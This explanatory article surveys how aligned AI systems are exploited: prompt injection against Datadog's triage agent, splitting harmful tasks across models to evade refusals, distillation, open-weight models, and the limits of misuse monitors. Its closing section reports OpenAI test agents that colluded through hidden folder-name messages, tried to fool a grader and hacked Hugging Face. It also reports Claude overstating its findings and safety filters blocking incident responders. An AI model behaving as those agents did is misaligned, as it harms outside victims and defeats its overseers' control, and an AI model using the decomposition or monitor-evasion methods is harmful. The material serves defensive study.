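# How hostile actors exploit aligned AI systems, and what worst-case game theory says about defence

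## What does it mean to exploit or subvert an aligned AI?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people set for them. An aligned AI system tries to do what its developers and legitimate users want, within the limits they set. Such a system can still do serious harm if someone else manipulates it. A criminal can pose as an ordinary customer and ask for help. An outsider can give the system a forged instruction, or feed it false information that leads it to the wrong conclusion. The system then helps the attacker while still trying to serve its developers and legitimate users, because it cannot tell them apart.

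The problem has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, that a language model on its own has little power to change anything, so many of its failures end with a bad answer on a screen. An agent, however, acts on its mistake and bases its next decision on the result.

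### Aligned with whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give the usual narrow definition: an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They separate this from the ethical question of what anyone ought to want. The definition is incomplete because designers and users can want different things. A user who asks a chatbot for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) wants something the developer forbids, and the chatbot cannot do what both want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition: a system is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. By that standard, a text generator that follows a propaganda ministry's instructions is aligned with the ministry but misaligned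 with nearly everyone who reads its output.

So it helps to name the party. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system should follow. The limits in the definition of an aligned system settle the ransomware case in the developer's favour.

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while security concerns what happens when somebody works to make it fail. A night porter can be loyal to his hotel and still give a room key to an impostor with the right surname and a good story, if he has no way to check. Similarly, somebody can lie to an AI system about why they want something, give it false data, or send it orders in its principal's name. Making the system more loyal would not prevent any of this, though better judgement might help up to a point.

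Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, met the same difficulty as a defender in July 2026. After an intrusion, its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The filters had worked roughly as their developers intended, but they stopped the victims of the intrusion. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

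An attacker can also spread a hostile plan across several requests, none of which reveals its purpose. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that a chain of steps that each look harmless can cause harm, especially on long tasks, and that misdescribing the goal may be enough to get past a model's restrictions. The support for this is more argument than measurement, but the argument explains why a model that would refuse the whole job may still complete all of its parts.

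Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that large-scale deliberate misuse depends on alignment, because an operator cannot carry out a plan, harmful or beneficial, with a system that does not reliably follow the operator's goals. Their subject is hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work, though they think a milder version of this tradeoff between alignment and misuse risk might hold for current systems. They also think that, in principle, some ways of aligning AI would not raise the risk of misuse. The risk depends largely on whose wishes the system puts first. A system that obeys any user is easy for criminals to misuse. One that keeps to its developer's limits is harder to misuse, provided that it can recognise when a request crosses them, but those limits offer no protection if the developer has bad intentions. Martin addresses this last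 kind of danger in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, where he distinguishes between catastrophes that follow from human decisions and those in which AI systems work against their operators. One of his examples of human misuse is people using an aligned AI to wage a war of extinction.

### Who attacks, and what they want

States mostly want information and advantage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It exported the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

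Criminals often steal data to make money. The same account covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them also stole a victim's API key, a credential that lets software use a paid AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Propagandists want to influence what people believe, or at least what they pay attention to. They may try to convince a voter of a false story or bury true ones under so much noise that people stop looking. Anthropic lists state propaganda institutions among its actors, alongside commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

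The remaining kind of actor is an AI system pursuing a goal that nobody approved. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat and tried to trick the automated grader into accepting their answers. They broke into Hugging Face as part of an effort to learn how to exploit the grading system. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' motive is a little less certain than the events, because the outside investigators relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part in the hacking and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

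### Four routes to the same result

The simplest way to exploit an aligned AI system is misuse, in which a user gets it to help with harm that its developer forbids. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. The criminal got this help as a customer, without breaking into any system.

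Hijacking, the plainest form of subversion, is different because an outsider makes someone else's AI system act against the people it serves. In February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw began probing public code repositories for weaknesses. The security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) confirmed the campaign. The account described itself as an autonomous AI agent, but a human could have written that. One target was the software company Datadog, which uses Claude to sort the problem reports that strangers submit. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) recounts how the attacker filed two reports containing orders meant for the AI, including one to relabel every open report. This was an attempt at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that it follows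 them as if they came from its principal. Claude identified the injection and carried on sorting. The attacker did get into a separate automated workflow through an ordinary coding flaw, but Datadog's other protections limited the attacker to one harmless change outside the main code.

An attacker can also corrupt what a model reads or learns without changing its instructions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a stop sign with a few pixels altered. A person still sees a stop sign, but a self-driving car may classify it as something else, even though the car is still trying to obey the rules of the road. Attackers can also use data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. Baek and colleagues describe how false content can enter an agent's reasoning,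 remain in its stored memory and later prompt an unauthorised action. The 22 attack studies they examined closely tested these persistent effects less than attacks on a single agent's prompts, memory or tools, so the persistent effects are also among the less well understood.

A hostile AI system can also attack directly, without deceiving an assistant on the victim's side. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Its action log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was, but five days later OpenAI said that the attackers were its own models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

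Real operations mix these categories. If hackerbot-claw was what it claimed to be, it was a hostile AI attempting a hijack. Someone using a stolen API key is an outsider to the company that owns the account but looks like a paying user to the company that runs the model.

### What the 2018 report got right

Brundage and colleagues described most of these routes in a 2018 report, when they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They cited a survey in which 62% of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected an AI-based attack within twelve months.

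*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* started from four properties of AI. It does certain tasks more cheaply than people do, copies of it can work in parallel, it spreads quickly, and it puts distance between attackers and their victims. The report predicted three changes as a result. Existing threats would expand, because more people could afford to carry them out. New threats would appear, some of them aimed at weaknesses in AI systems themselves. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. The report's standard example was the fraudulent email written for one particular person. It works better than a mass mailing but used to take skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between quality and quantity. Automation would ease that trade-off. The report grouped the threats into digital, physical and political security, the last of which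 covered surveillance and propaganda.

Several of the digital forecasts have come true. One was that AI would help attackers evade detection. Anthropic's 2026 account describes a Russian-linked group whose agents watched for security products flagging its malware, then rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it. Another was that more people would be able to carry out attacks, and Anthropic found lone individuals sustaining campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A third was that attribution would get harder, and Anthropic's investigators now say that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. On the political side, the company reports surveillance systems designed to identify and monitor dissidents.

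This evidence has limits. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, says they are not typical, and was investigating misuse of its own product. The cases show that such attacks happen, but not how often. They also date from 2025 and 2026, after the five-year window closed. The cyber cases have no bearing on the physical scenarios, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister.

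*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also covers only intentional harm, in which a person or organisation sets out to undermine someone's security, and leaves unintended harm to the field of AI safety. That division has not held up well. The Hugging Face intrusion used the methods the paper predicted, although no person or organisation had set out to undermine anyone's security.

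### Two people and two cafés

Brundage and colleagues also asked where the contest between attackers and defenders would settle in the long run, but left the question open. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, provides terms for describing such a contest.

Ana and Ben are the players in a simple game. Each walks to one of two cafés, north or south, and they cannot phone each other. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing, such as "always go north" or "toss a coin". A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

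Suppose first that they are friends and want to meet. Each gets 1 if they pick the same café and 0 if they miss each other. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both always going north is one equilibrium, and both always going south is another.

Now suppose that Ben owes Ana money and would rather not see her. The cafés and the available strategies stay as they were, and only the payoffs change:

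| | Ben goes north | Ben goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes north** | Ana 1, Ben −1 | Ana −1, Ben 1 |
| **Ana goes south** | Ana −1, Ben 1 | Ana 1, Ben −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Always going north worked perfectly when Ana and Ben were friends, but now it loses every time, because Ben learns her habit and goes south. No pair of fixed habits is an equilibrium any more, since whoever is losing would switch. The only equilibrium is for both to toss a coin. If Ana goes north with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*, her average payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). At *p* = ½ her average payoff is zero whatever Ben does, and at any other *p* he can make it negative. Zero is therefore her maximin value, the best result a player can guarantee whatever the others do.

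Few real attackers are as completely opposed to their victims as Ben is to Ana. An extortionist wants the ransom more than the victim's ruin, and OpenAI's agents gained nothing from Hugging Face's losses themselves. Treating an opponent as zero-sum is deliberately pessimistic, which is useful when the defender does not know what the other side wants. Often the defender does not even know who it is dealing with, as when the safety filters mistook Hugging Face's staff for attackers.

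We can then use game theory to ask two questions about AI systems and the people around them. The first is what cooperation the players can sustain, without giving anyone a reason to break it, when they stand to gain from working together. The second is what a single player can still guarantee when one of the others may be hostile.

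## How do attackers get a well-behaved model to help them?

A well-behaved model will usually refuse a plain request for help with a crime. Attackers can instead lie about what the work is for, or split it into steps that each look harmless. They can also use a different model that never had safeguards or has lost them. In 2025 a group of spies both lied about their work and split it up, and the company whose model they used published an account of it.

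### A false story about the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

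The operators had built a program that sat between them and Claude. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. It handed these to separate copies of Claude, none of which saw the whole plan. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing.

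The lie was believable because companies do pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers and spies scan the same networks and try the same passwords, but testers have the owner's permission. Claude could judge whether the story was plausible, but it could not check the permission, which is recorded in a contract outside the conversation. A model that refused everyone who told this story would also refuse honest testers, much as the safety filters blocked Hugging Face's staff in July 2026.

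Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging from the pace and volume of requests. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from looking around to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent between two and ten minutes reviewing the work and approving it. At its busiest the system made several requests a second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected itself the next day.)

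Most of the intrusions failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successes. Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025) reported that four victims lost confidential data and that China denied involvement. Part of the attackers' trouble was that Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

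Outsiders quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* were divided about the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. He also said the techniques were all off the shelf and already detectable. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose a closely watched American model when they could have built their own, and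 suspected that they wanted to be seen.

Klein himself qualified the headline figure, telling CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. The figure covers only tactical work, so it leaves this out. Klein also thought the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. The objections are fair, but nobody outside Anthropic can settle them because the company holds the logs. They concern how new and how autonomous the campaign was, and don't affect the simpler point that a false story and a set of small tasks were enough to get Claude to help intruders.

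An attacker's false story need not involve security. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, posing as people who did not exist. The operators' instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to invented people. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway, including with users who had disclosed a serious illness. A false story cannot fully explain those cases, because the model had enough information to stop.

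### Cutting a harmful task into harmless pieces

GTG-1002's framework relied on a method that researchers had already measured. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many harmful jobs consist of a hard, innocent part and an easy, malicious part. An attacker can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the malicious part to a weak model that does not.

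Their main test asked for a working program with a deliberate security flaw in it, the sort of thing someone might slip into a shared code project. The strong model wrote a secure version without hearing anything about the flaw, and the weak model then edited the flaw in. The researchers ran 300 such cases and had GPT-4 judge whether the program both worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the best of their strong models, scored 0% by itself. The weaker models did as follows:

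| Weaker model | Alone | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus failed alone because it refused, while the weaker models failed mostly because they could not write the program. When the researchers divided the task but gave both halves to Llama 2 70B, its success rate was still only 3%, so the gain came from pairing the models. Claude 3 Opus behaved well throughout, writing secure code for someone who asked for it. Jones and colleagues also showed that a weak model can generate the innocent questions when a person cannot see how to divide a task.

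These models are now far out of date, and the test had weaknesses. A separate run of Claude 3 Opus had generated the programming questions, and no human expert checked the grading. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier experiments on splitting, including this one, used tasks that strong models would answer without refusing or that people had to check by hand. To build a harder test, they started with 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 in biology that well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong, but that strong models without such guards could answer.

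GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of these questions when asked directly. When a weak model broke each question into innocent-looking parts and assembled the replies, the figure rose to 45%, and a better-trained splitter raised it to 51%. The best of the jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of refusing) reached only 19%. Splitting added only a few points for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that already answered 78% of the questions directly, and it made results worse on harmless questions that a model would answer anyway. The method therefore works by getting attackers past refusals rather than by making models more capable, so it matters most for the models that refuse most reliably. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were luck, and building a weapon takes much more than answering a biology question.

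An experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, came closer to what GTG-1002 did. A weaker model supervised a team of stronger agents on difficult hacking exercises. The supervisor knew the goal but described each piece of the work to its agents as ordinary engineering. It solved none of the exercises alone, but between 37 and 40% with the team.

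### Why checking one request is not enough

If innocent people send the same request as an attacker, even a better filter can't tell them apart by checking that request alone.

Suppose a harmful task needs *n* pieces, and a filter blocks each request for a piece with probability *b*, independently and regardless of who sends it. An attacker who asks once for each piece gets all of them with probability (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With four pieces and a filter that blocks 1% of these requests, the attacker succeeds about 96% of the time. Blocking half of them cuts that to about 6%, but also blocks half of the innocent requests for the same pieces. If the attacker can try each piece twice, the probability of success rises to (1 − *b*²)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 32% even when the filter blocks half of the requests.

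Testing one model at a time fails for a related reason. A safety test of Claude 3 Opus would have shown that it never produced flawed code on demand, and a test of Llama 2 70B would have shown that it almost never could. Both results would have been correct, but neither would have predicted the 43% success rate of the two models combined. A developer cannot fix this by testing more thoroughly before release, because somebody else may publish a useful partner model a month later.

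A defender therefore has to look at requests together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that this also has limits. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a task. They could belong to three students who have never met, or to one attacker who combines the answers on their own computer. The company receives the same requests in the same order in both cases, so any rule that uses only those requests must act identically in both. Even a perfect understanding of the requests would not help, because the danger depends on where the answers go afterwards.

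### Watching the whole account

If an attacker does keep to one account, its history helps defenders detect the attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tested Llama Guard, a model built to classify messages as safe or unsafe, on single requests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on examples of split tasks raised the second score to 0.76. They then kept a record of each user's most suspicious requests and gave the whole record to a larger model, which raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker could still weaken this defence by hiding the relevant requests among many harmless ones.

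Anthropic caught GTG-1002 in roughly this way. The group had persuaded Claude to help, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic pieced the campaign together from separate sessions. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into some of its targets.

Timing is a general weakness of this kind of monitoring. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the same scale for telling split attacks from innocent work overall. But on split tasks, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm when it would be useful, after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had finished the job. In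 one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and at message 68 it mails out the stolen passwords. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that is still innocent, and one at message 71 would come after the passwords had gone.

Attackers can also spread the pieces of an attack over many accounts. In the 2026 experiment with the team of agents, a standard monitor, which reads one session at a time, caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks but nearly every attack that stayed within one session. Brown and colleagues built an alternative that groups similar requests from different users and runs a second model when suspicious ones accumulate. They hid attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. The new monitor caught 66% of campaigns and the standard one caught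 55%, while each wrongly refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 15,000 harmless ones. The new monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a commercial service has far more of it than the experiment did.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much any such monitor could achieve if it knew exactly what each request provides, and found that this depends on how innocent users behave. If innocent users keep returning under recognisable accounts, the defender can be suspicious of newcomers. It could then stop all 91 test tasks on a first attempt by refusing about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same pieces. If innocent users also arrive under fresh accounts, it would have to refuse 17.5%. Even when innocent users keep their accounts, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each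 piece and 92% with sixteen. The traffic was artificial, so these figures do not estimate how often real attacks succeed, but they show why the paper's remedies focus on identity rather than better analysis of requests. Examples include linking accounts reliably or making new ones expensive, either of which would reduce ordinary users' privacy or convenience.

### Copying a guarded model

Companies that want a model's abilities for themselves can try to copy it. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a common and legitimate way to make a smaller, cheaper model, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of doing it to Claude covertly and without permission. The largest campaigns, over periods of different lengths in 2026, were these:

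| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two mostly collected conversations through middlemen. SenseTime bought records of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training.

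This is a route to misuse because the student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It learns to reason and write code as the teacher does, but the classifiers, account monitoring and bans that the teacher's developer uses don't cover it. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied conversations contain little about either. Both that research and the attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these developers. As far as the report shows, the developers wanted better products rather than weapons, and the danger comes from whoever later uses the copied model.

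The campaigns were also a severe test of account bans. Alibaba had two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together. It also asks some users to prove who they are when there are signs that they are reselling access or working from a country it does not serve, and bans those who fail.

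Sun and colleagues recommend making new accounts more expensive. Identity checks do this, but they only establish who opened an account. The resellers in these cases used false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. A stolen key can get an attacker past identity checks because its rightful owner may have passed them all. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. A ban then also cuts off the owner, at least until the owner gets a new key.

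Better safeguards on one model can also lead attackers to switch to another. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Companies can respond by sharing what they find. The people behind the dating apps used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for suggested replies and pictures, so no developer could see the whole operation from its own records. Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers. But sharing requires someone to have records, usually comes after the harm, and reaches only those on the distribution list, which was Beaumont's complaint about GTG-1002.

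### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it privately. There may be no records of how it is used. The developer cannot see what users ask, ban them, or withdraw the copies. If the model's safeguards are weak, an attacker does not need to invent a story to get its help.

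The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or attempting offensive operations. But it was less capable than the best of the guarded models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain the gap. If so, copying passes on less of the dangerous skill than the number of exchanges might suggest.

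An attacker choosing between a guarded model and a downloaded one has to weigh the guarded model's greater ability against the risk of refusal and detection, and that advantage in ability may not last. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 considerably more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on one of the tests used in the paper. Splitting an attack between models also makes the gap less important, because a downloaded model can do the malicious parts and a guarded model the difficult ones.

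Moonshot tried a different safeguard for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the exercises used in later training, while keeping general coding, instead of teaching the model to refuse. An advantage for open weights is that users have no refusal to strip out. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

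Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored 33%. Filtering therefore removed less than a fifth of what would otherwise have been a 57-point rise. This is probably because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and repairing them, which Moonshot had deliberately kept. The company argues that the skill also helps organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot will have no way of knowing whether users are inspecting their own software or looking for flaws to attack.

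## What changes when cyberattacks are run by AI agents?

A cyberattack is a series of separate jobs, and until recently skilled people had to do most of them. Lockheed Martin, an American arms company, divides these jobs into seven stages, which it calls the kill chain. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance) and prepares a harmful program suited to its weaknesses (weaponisation). The attacker then gets the program to the target, perhaps by email (delivery), and the program uses a flaw to gain access (exploitation). Next the attacker sets up a way to stay inside (installation) and a hidden channel for sending orders (command and control). In the last stage, the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack, such as copying files or shutting down a service.

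An AI agent can link these stages because it reads the result of one step and chooses the next. GTG-1002 had Claude do this in 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers of every class it investigated using agents this way, helped by attack frameworks that anyone can download.

The amount of human direction varies a lot. Some attackers only asked Claude to help write malware. Others had it run commands inside a victim's network while a person chose each target. In the most automated cases, groups of agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days. Agents did nearly all the work when one affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens (which let software act as a signed-in user) from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

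People still mostly chose whom to attack, reviewed what the agents had stolen and worked out how to make money from it. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting devices that nobody had updated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. The cost of attacks has changed most.

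### The falling cost of being detected

Security products often recognise malware by fixed features of its code. Once defenders have identified a malicious program, they can distribute a description of it and block it everywhere. The attacker then has to build something new. This used to take skilled labour, so each detection gave the defenders some time.

Anthropic uses the name GTG-20006 for a Russian-linked espionage group that it connects with Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents repeatedly tested and rebuilt its malware until no security product flagged it, then put each version that passed on disposable servers, ready for use. Other scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens automatically. The operators stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions for these workflows.

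The operation was broad as well as persistent. To reach people connected with Ukraine, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took. The loop is also limited because it works best against products that attackers can test against in advance. Changing a program's code is easier than hiding what it does. For example, a spy who wants a whole mailbox still has to copy it, and a defender can watch for that.

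Cheaper labour also changes who is worth attacking. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use a simple model in which criminals attack only if they expect to earn more than the attack costs. Suppose a small firm has a one in twenty chance of paying a $10,000 ransom. Attacking it is worth $500 on average, which would not cover a week of an expert's time. If agents can make the attempt for $20, thousands of such firms become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations with weak defences have been safe mainly because attackers were too busy to bother with them.

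Anthropic's cases fit this argument. A single political hacker tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one method with small changes. The criminal hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed to do so.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic picked those cases because they were striking. A broader sample comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations. Most of the activity was preparation:

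| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, not whether an attack will succeed.

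The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated copying of data 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

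Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from Anthropic getting better at detection. Their sample also includes only users who were caught and whose accounts had enough detail to classify. The study is therefore better evidence of how the banned users' work changed than of how many attackers there are.

The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of how dangerous the attacker is. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry an attack from one stage to the next.

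### An attack that nobody ordered

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went further than GTG-20006's, because they also chose the target, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

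In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they shared an internal store of software packages and found that they could leave messages in it as folder names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the automated grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they began looking for a way to fool it. One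 agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the others.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because other test runs stored there might reveal how the grader worked. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day agents used malicious datasets to run commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

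OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. METR's explanation fits better with the agents' belief that having the right flag was not enough. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group, and some may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

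OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Some models had earned rewards for cheating or breaking out of the intended set-up, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents.

People had several chances to stop the agents. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the store had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found another route the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

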